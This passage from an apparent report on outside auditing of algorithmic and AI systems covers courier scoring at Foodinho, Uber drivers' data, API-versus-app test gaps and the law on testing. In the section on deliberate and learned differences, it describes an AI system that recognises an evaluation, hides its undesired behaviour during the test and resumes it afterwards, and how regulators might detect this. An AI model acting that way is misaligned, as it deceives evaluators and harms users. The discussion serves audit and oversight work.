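Italy's data protection authority could inspect the system internally. It was already investigating Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, which had sent an automatic deactivation message to a courier killed in a road accident. In July 2023, after receiving a report about the app, inspectors returned to the company and examined its servers. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) records Foodinho's explanation that the rating was left over from an old version of the app and that the system gave every courier the same 4.5. The inspectors checked the value and found that it was 4.5. Foodinho said it deleted the entry in January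 2024.

If Foodinho's explanation is correct, the hidden score didn't measure anyone's performance. A second volunteer with a much worse work record could have shown this early, because their phone would also have sent 4.5.

In a database, the inspectors also found a second set of ratings for couriers in Italy, which the phone traffic had not revealed. These ratings were calculated from customers' feedback. Foodinho said it didn't use them in Italy. It also said that it never blocked Italian couriers for a "bad rating", but the Garante Privacy decision cites a company file showing that staff had disconnected couriers for that reason.

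The researchers' finding about location was better supported. The regulator confirmed that Foodinho had sent off-duty couriers' locations to outside companies without their knowledge. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million for this and other breaches of data protection law, which affected more than 35,000 couriers, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024).

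### Whether a courier's score is social scoring

The Foodinho decision came before Article 5 applied, but a similar app today might raise the question of social scoring. Traffic analysis could show that a score exists and, if repeated, how it changes. An accuser would also have to show that the score led to the kind of bad treatment the ban covers.

The excellence score is a better candidate than the hidden one because it did affect couriers' work. It covered their last 28 days of activity and gave those with higher scores priority in choosing shifts. In Florence, the number of deliveries made up 45% of the score, customer feedback 33%, work at the busiest times 17% and missed shifts 5%.

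A score of this kind evaluates people over time and affects how the company treats them. But it uses data about delivery work to allocate delivery work, so the setting is not unrelated. An accuser would instead have to argue that the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate, perhaps because couriers who fell ill lost the best shifts for weeks afterwards. Foodinho could reply that a delivery record is not "social behaviour". The accuser's case would be stronger if the score had used couriers' movements in their free time, but none of its four components did.

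Outsiders could test the effect of a hidden score by combining traffic analysis with the Instacart method. Foodinho's couriers booked shifts on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 pm. Fifty couriers in one city could open the booking page at one of those times, and each could record the available shifts and any scores in the app's traffic. If couriers with the same excellence score but different hidden scores consistently saw different shifts, the hidden score, or something closely related to it, probably affected their work. If every hidden score was 4.5, the researchers could drop the accusation.

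### What drivers' own records show about Uber

Users can sometimes get information that appears neither on the screen nor in the phone's traffic by asking the company for their data. People in the UK and the EU have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Uber drivers in the UK can't see what a passenger paid for a trip, and Uber forbids them to ask, but Uber's replies to drivers' data requests included passengers' fares.

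*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses data obtained under this right to study the effects of dynamic pricing, which Uber introduced in London in February 2023. Before then, Uber kept a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. Under dynamic pricing, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers, requested data on behalf of its members, and 258 drivers contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

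Each reply typically contained 40 to 45 files. Uber had not numbered the trips, so the researchers matched payments to trips by their times. They also found that from February 2022 the column for the original fare no longer showed what the passenger had paid. Drivers and passengers confirmed that it showed this amount again from February 2023. The team couldn't calculate Uber's share for the year in between. Without those checks, they might have mistaken a change in record-keeping for a change in pay.

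Uber had said its average share remained stable, and the records support this, with a mean of 25% both before and after the change. But the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. It also tended to keep a larger share of expensive fares, which a simple average of percentages does not show. Suppose Uber keeps 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare. The average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £15.50 of the £50 total, or 31%.

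Drivers' hourly pay also fell by 14% after adjustment for inflation, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Those figures include the time drivers spent waiting for a job. Without waiting time, hourly pay fell by only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91, so most of the drop came from longer waits.

New drivers joined during this period, which could distort the averages, so the team looked separately at 114 drivers who had worked throughout. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. If each driver had been equally likely to gain or lose, a split this uneven would almost never happen by chance. But the drivers all worked in the same market, so an influx of new drivers or a fall in demand could have reduced most people's pay at once. Binns and colleagues therefore do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. They can attribute the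 variation in Uber's share to dynamic pricing, because each trip's fare and pay show this directly.

The study did not test for discrimination, and its sample would be poorly suited to that because only 4% of the drivers, about ten people, were women.

Pooling requests also takes persistence. Binns and colleagues report that platforms often replied only after complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. The European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research found that platform workers struggled to exercise their data rights in every country it studied.

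### Who donates, and how donors differ

People are more likely to donate records if something has gone wrong. Suppose a delivery company has wrongly suspended 50 of its 1,000 couriers. A campaign group asks for records, and 40% of those 50 respond, compared with 4% of the other 950. The group receives records from 20 wrongly suspended couriers and 38 others. Wrongly suspended couriers make up 34% of its sample but only 5% of the workforce.

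The 20 records would still prove that 20 wrongful suspensions had happened, which may be enough for a complaint, but they can't show how common such suspensions are. Binns and colleagues faced the same problem with 258 volunteers from about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. The share of men in their sample was similar to that in official figures for private-hire drivers, but 58% of the volunteers were under 40, compared with 32% in the official figures. Researchers can correct for age by giving older drivers' records more weight, but they can't correct for a grievance if nobody has measured how common it is in the wider workforce.

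If migrant couriers among the donors earn less than others, the reason may be discrimination, but they may also work at quieter times or ride bicycles instead of motorcycles. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if the records include them, and The Markup's mortgage study was weak because its records left some out. Comparing each person's pay before and after a change avoids the problem of differences between people, but something else may have changed at the same time, as with Uber.

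Coordinated volunteers provide better evidence because researchers control what they do, while the accounts and histories are still the volunteers' own. Researchers could also randomly choose which volunteers change something, such as the age or sex stated in their profile. That would combine the real histories of data donation with the random assignment of a matched test, but it can't randomise a trait that the company already knows from official documents.

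### Protecting the people in the records

Leaked records can harm the people who donated them. A driver's trips may reveal where they live, when they pray and which doctor they visit. An employer could suspend a courier it recognises in a published study. The records may also describe people who never agreed to take part, such as passengers, or the friends a child mentions to a chatbot.

Researchers who collect this material become responsible for it under data protection law. Binns and colleagues carried out a data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks to the people in the records, and obtained approval from their university's ethics committee. The drivers had signed documents authorising Worker Info Exchange to request and receive their data for research and advocacy. The original files stayed on a dedicated laptop in the organisation's office, and only one senior staff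 member could use it. Before the university team received the data, a program removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's Uber number with a code. Worker Info Exchange or the driver could reverse the code, but the researchers could not.

Removing names doesn't always protect drivers' identities, because a company can match a published trip to a driver in its own records by time and route alone. Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing only totals for groups of drivers and keeping the individual trips for a regulator or a court.

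## Why tested behaviour may differ from ordinary behaviour

Matched applications, fake accounts and test prompts show only what happened to a tester, unlike records donated by real users. Test results are evidence about real users only if the system treats them as it treats testers. It can treat the two groups differently even when nobody is trying to mislead the tester.

### Updates without notice

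Companies change AI products many times a year, often without an announcement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined how ChatGPT responds to users with delusions or conspiracy theories. Another language model played the user for 20 exchanges. Graders scored harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. In mid-August 2025, a version of ChatGPT-5 scored about ten times higher for harmful behaviour than for helpful behaviour. In early October, a version with the same name showed roughly the opposite pattern.

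The August results came from an earlier study, so differences in procedure might explain part of the change. But the scores for an older model, GPT-4o, hardly moved between the same two dates. An unannounced change to ChatGPT-5 is therefore the more likely explanation.

An update after a test doesn't erase a recorded violation, but it may stop anyone from repeating the test. An update during a test can create a false difference between two groups of accounts, unless the tester runs both groups at the same time. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, avoided this problem with a program that prepared every session, waited until all were ready, and then submitted the same question to all of them within seconds.

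### The programming interface and the product

Researchers often test a chatbot through its application programming interface (API), which lets their software send questions straight to the model. This is faster and cheaper than typing into the app. But the app may add hidden instructions, filters, memory and web search, all of which can change the answer.

Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through the API and in the app with the same 14 opening prompts, and research assistants pasted the messages into the app by hand. GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was nearly twice as high through the API as in the app, and it suggested outside help 40 times more often in the app. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app, but the difference was smaller. An auditor who used only the API would therefore have overstated the harm from the older model, understated the harm from the newer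 one and exaggerated the improvement between them. OpenAI presented these API versions in its documentation as a way to evaluate the models in the app. The study was small and its human graders agreed only moderately, but the main results were the same whichever grader's scores the team used.

From March to May 2026, Wang and colleagues ran a larger comparison of APIs and apps, using nine standard tests on seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app, and the gap was sometimes much larger. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points worse in the app. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but worse in the app (90.8% to 93.9%).

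The team then tried to make the API behave like the app. They added publicly circulated versions of the apps' hidden instructions, but this reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning didn't reliably close it either. Companies don't confirm that the app and the API run exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from a difference between models. Either way, an auditor can't convert API results into results for the app.

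The noise floor was also higher in the apps than through the API. When the team repeated a question, one answer was right and the other wrong in 5.2% of comparisons in the apps and 3.1% through the API. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the figures were 9.1% and 3.5%. An auditor who measures the noise floor through the API and then tests the app could mistake ordinary variation for unequal treatment.

The public chatbot app isn't always the right thing to test. If a letting agency's software sends tenancy applications to a model through the API, an API test with the same instructions is closer to the agency's system.

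### Location, history and length of use

To make their comparison fair, Wang and colleagues turned off memory, opened a fresh browser for every question, and used one network and one type of subscription for each company. Real users differ in location, subscription and history. When X limited Grok's image generation to paying users, a tester with a free account could have concluded that the problem had disappeared. A tester with an account in Texas can't tell whether Meta is obeying a court order that protects only children in New Mexico.

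Long use is harder to imitate in a test. Kirgis and colleagues suspected that a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may help it reinforce delusions, but they couldn't test this. They found that behaviour also changed within a conversation. In the app, GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth exchange and less often later, while ChatGPT-5 rarely did so at first and did so most often near the end. Their overall rates were similar, but a four-message test would have made GPT-4o look safer and missed ChatGPT-5's increase as the user's delusions continued.

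Kirgis and colleagues report that OpenAI moved some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model, and that researchers had no way to run large-scale automated tests of this. An auditor looking for exploitation most needs to see those conversations.

### Tests that a website blocks

Websites often limit or block automated visitors. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 questions every three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a limit. At 150 messages every three hours, 800 conversations of four messages each would take 64 hours, not counting pauses.

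Blocking can also bias the results. Suppose a tester sends 500 applications with German names and 500 with Turkish names through a letting agency's website. The site's security software blocks 50 of the German applications and 150 of the Turkish ones. The agency invites half of the remaining applicants in each group, so it appears to treat them equally. But if the blocked applications are counted, the invitation rates are 45% for German names and 35% for Turkish names.

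The 10-point gap is evidence of discrimination if the software also blocks real applicants with Turkish names, but the tester can infer nothing from it about real applicants if the software reacted only to some feature of the tester's program. The tester should therefore record every block as an outcome and resend some of the blocked applications by hand.

### Deliberate and learned differences

In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, cars detected official tests and polluted less during them. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro et al., 2025) cites the scandal as a warning for AI audits. The paper studies a simpler risk, in which the system stays the same but the company chooses which records the auditor sees.

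The disparate impact ratio is the rate of favourable decisions in the less successful group divided by the rate in the other group. A common rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. In one set of income data, the true ratio was 0.67. A company that handed over a tenth of the records could make the ratio look like 0.95 and still pass all seven statistical checks of whether the sample was representative. With a fifth of the records, the highest ratio that escaped detection was 0.84, still above the 0.8 threshold. In another dataset, the true ratio was 0.32, and no sample that escaped detection had a ratio above 0.35.

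Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors choose the sample themselves, make it large, combine several checks and keep the right to consult the full dataset. Outside testers mostly avoid the problem because they create their own records. Official reviewers who rely on the company's data, as Meta's reviewer does under the US housing settlement, face a greater risk.

An AI system may also learn to behave differently during a test without anyone intending it. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 give the example of a system that learns to recognise an evaluation, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. They class this as a deceptive technique, which may be prohibited if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

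This example would help an accuser prove only part of a breach of the ban on manipulation. The technique must also distort somebody's behaviour, and the guidelines don't specify whose. The evaluator is the person deceived, but the harm would probably fall on users. An accuser could argue that the evaluator approved a dangerous app because it behaved well during the test, or that the behaviour it resumed afterwards was itself manipulative. The second argument seems safer, because it doesn't depend on how a court treats a deceived evaluator.

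Outsiders cannot easily prove that a system recognised an evaluation. A regulator could tell the company about one batch of tests, keep a second batch secret, and run both on the same day with the same questions and the same kind of account. A difference well beyond random variation would show that something about the announced tests changed the answers. It would not show whether the company had arranged the change or the system had learned it.

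### Safeguards and what they detect

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests through the ordinary app or website | Better behaviour towards known auditors; differences between the API and the product | A system that recognises a test from its wording |
| The same test on several dates | Updates, and bad behaviour that returns after an inspection | Short-lived changes between the dates |
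| A statistical comparison of two interfaces or two dates | Whether the answers differ overall | The reason for a difference, and whether it matters legally |
| Comparison with real users' records | Whether testers and users get different treatment | Whether the cause is a user's history, an unusual group of donors or recognition of the tester |

The last safeguard works better if volunteers also run the tester's script as well as handing over old records. Suppose 50 adult users of a companion app type the script into their own accounts while the tester sends it from 50 new ones. If the app tries to sell upgrades mainly to the volunteers, the new accounts are a poor guide to how it treats established users. Differences in wording or timing can't explain this result, as they could if the tester compared new conversations with old ones.

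For the statistical comparison, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that needs only the text of the answers:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect about ten answers to each from both sources, A and B.
2. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token, which is a word or part of a word.
3. Average these counts for pairs within A, pairs within B, and pairs with one answer from each.
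4. Calculate the distance between the sources: the average within A, plus the average within B, minus twice the average between them.
5. Shuffle the labels A and B many times, as in AdFisher's permutation test, to see how often chance produces a distance as large.

If the average number of matches is 12 within A, 11 within B and 8 between them, the distance is 12 + 11 − (2 × 8) = 7. If both sources run the same model with the same settings, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero.

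In simulations, the method typically had 77% power to detect changes such as compressing a model to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each test cost under $1. Eleven services gave answers that differed significantly from those of the models Meta had released. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two would differ by chance alone.

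Later work found the method less reliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it usually detected compression of a smaller model only about 5% of the time, no better than its rate of false alarms. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software, so a significant result doesn't prove that a company has substituted another model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes an alternative, but it requires a full copy of the declared model, which outsiders don't have for products such as ChatGPT.

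The comparison is still a useful warning and takes little effort. An auditor can send the same 25 prompts to the app every week and, if the answers change significantly, analyse the audit results from before and after that date separately. The prompts should resemble those in the audit, because an update may change how an app talks to lonely children without affecting its answers about history.

### Whether outputs are enough

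*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs access to more than a model's outputs. Auditors can search for weaknesses more effectively if they can examine the model's internal workings, and they can learn how the company trained and tested it by reading the company's documents. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares testing by outputs alone to doing biology without a microscope. A model's behaviour depends on where a company deploys it, and no tester can try every input, but inspecting its internals might reveal a harmful capability that no test had triggered.

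The objection that an app may treat testers differently is strongest against audits that find nothing. If the app does so, the rule of three puts no upper limit on the rate of prohibited replies to other users, and even a million clean replies to testers are little evidence of what it tells everyone else.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defend output-only access as the minimum that every auditor should have. They argue that an output is conclusive evidence of what the system did, while evidence such as training data or code is less conclusive. Testing outputs also doesn't expose trade secrets, and the same test still works after the company changes its model. They accept that such tests can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that some audits need further access.

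Another advantage of ordinary outside testers is that the company can't easily steer them. They choose the questions and the dates, and to treat them better, the company would first have to pick them out from its other users. This protection is weaker if the system can recognise a test from its content, but even then testers can borrow the wording of real users' messages.

The case for relying on outputs is stronger for Article 5 than for AI safety in general, because many of the bans concern what a system does to people. Inspecting a model's internals might show that it is capable of manipulating a child, but one well-documented log from the app is enough to prove attempted manipulation. The log would not prove harm or show how often the app does this.

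Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) note in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that external researchers and civil society groups typically see only outputs, while regulators can often see documents, logs or the system itself. A regulator who follows up an outsider's complaint should ask for the version that was running on the date of the test, because the current one may behave differently.

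## When outside testing is lawful

A company can't easily steer outside testers when it doesn't know who they are, but testers usually have to lie to stay anonymous, which is a legal risk. Other parts of testing carry legal risks too. Opening an account means accepting its terms, collecting pages in bulk can involve copyright and data-protection law, and asking an image generator for certain images can be a serious crime.

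### Lying about identity

Lying is rarely illegal in itself. Fraud usually requires that someone lose something by relying on the lie, and when a tester asks about a flat, the agent loses only a few minutes. In the 1990s, reporters for the US network ABC used false CVs to get jobs at Food Lion supermarkets, where they secretly filmed how staff handled meat. A jury awarded Food Lion about $5.5 million in punitive damages. In 1999 an appeals court overturned the fraud verdict and left the company with $2 in damages for trespass and disloyalty to an employer. Testers who never take the job or the flat are in a stronger legal position than those reporters.

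However, some lies told during a test are crimes. US federal law forbids false statements meant to influence a federally insured bank's loan decision, which is another reason for lending tests to stop at the enquiry stage. Using a real person's name or documents without permission can be identity theft, so a tester should invent the persona.

### Breaking a website's terms

Most large websites have terms of service that forbid fake accounts and automated data collection. A tester who opens an account normally agrees to these terms, so breaking them may be a breach of contract. The terms can also change. TikTok's terms allowed scraping for non-commercial purposes in 2021 but banned all automated extraction by the end of 2022.

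Platforms often penalize outside testers by disabling their accounts. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected political advertisements from volunteers. AlgorithmWatch had ended a similar study of Instagram a few weeks earlier because it feared that Facebook would sue.

Some companies do go to court to enforce their terms. LinkedIn spent five years in litigation with hiQ, a firm that scraped public profiles to predict which employees might resign. In 2022 a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and through fake accounts that its contractors had opened, and hiQ then accepted a judgment for $500,000. A company could bring the same kind of contract claim against an academic, though an academic would probably cause less damage than a business that sells the data. Terms may not cover people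 who never log in. In January 2024 the judge from the hiQ case ruled that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not forbid Bright Data, a scraping company, from collecting public pages while logged out.

The most important pending case concerns the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later ran the tests of ChatGPT and Grok. X sued the group in July 2023 for scraping posts for its reports on hate speech, and claimed the reports had cost X millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge dismissed the suit on 25 March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (quoted in Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on 30 September 2026 but has yet to decide, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*.

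The contract claim failed largely because X wanted compensation for what advertisers did after reading the reports. If the ruling stands, it will protect researchers from the most expensive kind of claim. It might not stop a platform from claiming the cost of the scraping itself, such as extra server load, although scraping a few thousand posts would cost very little. The Knight First Amendment Institute and other civil liberties groups have asked the courts to hold that using a website's terms to shut down public-interest research violates public policy, but the dismissal did not establish that rule.

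### Computer-crime law

For years American researchers also feared prison under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Some prosecutors argued that anyone who broke a website's terms had exceeded their access. Matias (2014), in *A Social Science Audit for Facebook's News Feed?*, reported that lawyers had told Christian Sandvig's research team to avoid scraping, and that fake accounts also risked prosecution.

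In 2016, Sandvig and other researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, wanted to open fictitious accounts on employment websites to test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act, though the ruling does not bind other courts. Because the researchers' plans did not violate the Act, the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such tests.

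The Supreme Court narrowed the Act for the whole country a year later in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had agreed to look up a number plate for money, using a database he was allowed to search for his work. The court held by six votes to three that this did not break the Act. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down. People exceed their authorised access only if they enter a part of a computer that is off limits to them, not if they misuse a part they are allowed to enter.

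In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract can too. The decision therefore makes prosecution for a fake account on a site open to everyone unlikely, but does not rule it out. In 2022 the Department of Justice reduced the risk further by telling federal prosecutors that fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites do not by themselves justify charges. A later administration can withdraw this policy.

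The risk is greater once a company has barred somebody. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held a company liable because it kept using Facebook after Facebook had told it by letter to stop. Using someone else's login is also risky. X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate included a computer-fraud claim, alleging that the group had used another organisation's login to an analytics service. The judge dismissed that claim too, because X had not shown the kind of technical loss that the Act requires.

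European law takes a similar position. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish illegal access that involves breaking a security measure. Its recitals state that a breach of terms of service alone should not lead to criminal liability. Member states may have stricter laws, so testers still have to check national rules.

### Copyright and technical locks

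A scraping study copies text and pictures that belong to other people. In the United States, copying them for analysis is often fair use, a defence that courts decide case by case. The EU's 2019 copyright directive explicitly lets universities and other research organisations copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and makes contract terms that forbid this unenforceable. Journalists and campaign groups that don't qualify as research organisations can use a second exception, but website owners can opt out of it.

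Section 1201 of the US copyright code forbids people to bypass technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, even if their later copying would be fair use. The Librarian of Congress reviews exemptions every three years. In 2024 researchers asked for one to cover tests of generative AI for bias and other harmful outputs. The Librarian refused, on advice that the obstacles they described, such as account bans and limits on use, came from the platforms' own rules and not from section 1201. That reasoning suggests that sending difficult prompts to a chatbot doesn't usually violate section 1201, but it doesn't protect a tester who decrypts an app's code or traffic.

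### Collecting personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data even if it is public. A campaign group that scrapes posts will usually rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against those of the people in the posts. It must also inform those people, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Data about ethnicity, health or sex life needs a further justification. Member states must make allowances for journalism and academic expression, but these vary, so the same study may be easier to run in one country than another.

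These duties can conflict with the need to keep evidence for a complaint. A researcher estimating how many of a chatbot's images are sexualised can delete each image after labelling it, but a regulator deciding whether one image broke the law will want the image, the request and the account name. One solution is to keep full records for a small set of confirmed cases, under tight security, and only labels and dates for the rest.

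Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to access data that is already public on the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must provide access without undue delay. The researchers need not belong to a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use it only to study systemic risks in the EU. This right is separate from the access to internal data that the Act gives vetted researchers.

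Article 40 does not mention scraping, but the European Commission has treated a ban on it as a possible breach. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several violations of the Act, including obstructing access to public data, partly through terms that forbade eligible researchers to scrape it. The decision helps anyone who studies posts on X, but not someone testing a letting agency or a small companion app, because Article 40 does not apply to either.

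### Whether testers can sue

A tester who has broken no law may still be unable to sue over what the test finds. US federal courts hear cases only from people who have suffered an injury themselves, and a tester who only pretended to want a flat, for example, seems to have suffered none.

The Supreme Court answered this objection in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, asked a company near Richmond, Virginia, about flats on four occasions. Its staff told her each time that nothing was available, but told a White tester that there were vacancies. The Fair Housing Act forbids telling anyone, because of race, that an available home is unavailable. The court held that this gives everyone a right to truthful information, so the lie injured Coleman even though she had expected it and did not intend to rent. The White tester had been told the truth and could not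 sue on that basis. The court also allowed the fair-housing group that ran the test to sue, because the company's conduct had allegedly impaired its counselling service and drained its resources.

*Havens* is still good law, but later decisions have narrowed its reach. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a breach of a statute isn't enough to sue without concrete harm. The court took *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023) to decide whether a disabled woman could sue hotels she never planned to visit because their websites lacked information about accessibility. She dropped her claims and the court dismissed the case as moot, so lower courts remain divided. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the court called *Havens* an unusual case and held that an organisation cannot create an injury by spending money to investigate or oppose something. A fair-housing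 group now has to show that the discrimination directly interfered with its other work, such as helping tenants, and the cost of the audit may not count.

These decisions matter more for some AI systems than for others. If a leasing chatbot tells a Black tester that a vacant flat has gone, the injury is the same as Coleman's. An advertising algorithm makes no false statement to the people it leaves out, and they may never find out. In *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), an appeals court let a woman sue after she and a White friend sat side by side, ran the same housing search and received different advertisements. She was looking for a home, and her friend's results showed what she was missing. In *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management* (2025), a woman alleged that landlords had used Facebook's tools to keep their advertisements from older users. Another appeals court rejected her suit because she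 had not shown a sufficiently personal injury. A group that audits advertising is therefore likely to have a stronger case if its plaintiff is actually looking for a home.

### Testing evidence in European courts

French criminal law expressly accepts testing. Since 2006, under Article 225-3-1 of the penal code, discrimination has been an offence even if the victim asked for the goods, service or contract only to demonstrate it, as long as there is proof that it happened. The rule grew out of tests by the campaign group SOS Racisme, which sent people of different origins to nightclubs and recorded who got in. France's highest court accepted such evidence in 2002. In 2017 parliament added a similar rule to civil law, which allows a defendant to be held liable to someone who was only testing, if that person suffered harm.

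The penal article refers to discrimination against a person who applied. That wording suits a test in which two real people visit the same letting agent, but is a poor fit for invented CVs because the employer has wronged no real applicant. Results from invented CVs can still support another person's claim or persuade a regulator to investigate.

EU law protects testers less than French law does. The Racial Equality Directive lets national courts infer discrimination from any kind of evidence, including statistics, and then requires the accused to disprove it. But in *Kratzer v. R+V* (2016), the Court of Justice held that someone who applies for a position only to claim compensation is not seeking employment, so the EU's rules on equal treatment at work don't protect them. It added that such a claim could be an abuse of rights. Member states may give more protection than the directives require,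 as France does. Elsewhere, the safest course is probably to use the test results to support a real applicant's claim or to give them to an equality body, as Global Witness did with its audits of Facebook's job advertisements.

### Imagery that is a crime to make

A tester can prove a violation in most systems by getting the system to commit one, but getting a system to produce child sexual abuse material would usually be a crime, whatever the tester's motive.

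The AI Act's general exclusion for research doesn't solve this, because it does not cover testing in the real world, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says the Commission's guidelines treat "use" as any use of a system after its release. An auditor who sends prompts to a live app is therefore using it, and the two new bans cover use as well as sale.

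The ban on child abuse material has a narrow exception for operators with a lawful reason, such as a police investigation. It has applied only since 2 December 2026, the Commission's guidance on it is still a draft, and no court has interpreted it. The exception also doesn't excuse a crime under national law. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to criminalise producing or possessing such material "without right", but lets them provide defences for scientific or similar purposes, so whether a tester has a defence depends on the country. An outside group should assume it has no defence unless the authorities confirm one in writing.

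The ban on intimate imagery is easier to test legally. An auditor who asks a nudifying app to undress a stranger harms the stranger and may break the ban under investigation. The auditor can instead upload a photograph of an adult colleague who has consented in writing. The test still shows whether the app asks for any proof of consent before making the image.

The United Kingdom is building a scheme for authorised testers. The AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that AI developers and child-protection groups have had to use indirect and imperfect methods because making or possessing child sexual abuse material is illegal. British law provides a defence for someone who can prove that making an image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but a journalist who relied on it would risk prison. The Internet Watch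 Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) notes that a tester could commit an offence even by creating such an image accidentally.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government authorise testers and give them a defence. It covers testing whether a technology can create prohibited material and investigating whether somebody built or adapted it to do so. The government first planned to cover only child abuse material. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) extended the plan to advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without consent.

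The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only lets ministers create the defence through regulations, which need Parliament's approval. Ministers do not appear to have made any by early December 2026, so no tester can yet rely on the scheme. The regulations may attach conditions and fees to each authorisation. The UK government argues in a policy paper that testers who seriously breach safety conditions may need to face a criminal fine.

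The scheme may be of little use to outside auditors even when it starts. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers, and AISI expects a small number of organisations to take part. The Act is worded broadly enough to include an independent group testing a product already on sale, but ministers would have to choose to authorise one.

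Another part of the Act, not yet in force in August 2026, will make it an offence to possess an AI model made or adapted to produce child abuse images. Once it is in force, a researcher who downloads such a model to study it will need authorisation or a defence, even if they generate no images.

Everyone else has to gather evidence without making the material. They can record an app's public advertising and its claims about what it will produce, provided those contain no illegal images, and report the app to the police or a hotline. This is weaker evidence than a successful prompt, but it may be enough for the authorities to test the app themselves.

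### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. The argument for one is that good-faith testers now depend on luck and money. Sandvig's case took four years, and the suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate has lasted more than three. A large organisation can survive a case that long, but a doctoral student whose contract or visa is about to expire may choose a safer subject. Companies also often set broader terms than they need. A representative of one large platform told researchers that the company didn't mind their scraping but kept its ban so that it could act against competitors.

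In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. They also asked for protection against account suspensions, which can end a study too. Companies could make such a promise quickly, but they could also withdraw it, and those with the most to hide would be the least likely to make it, whereas a statute would bind them all. An early draft of the US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have protected journalists and researchers who used scraping, donated data or research accounts, if they took reasonable steps to protect privacy and did not materially burden the platform. Congress has not passed the bill.

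Companies object that anybody can claim to be a researcher. Spammers and rivals would try to use a loose exemption. Sandvig recalled one company comparing scraping to digging a hole in a shop's floor for scientific purposes. Privacy advocates have a stronger objection, which is that the people whose data is scraped haven't consented. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through an academic's app.

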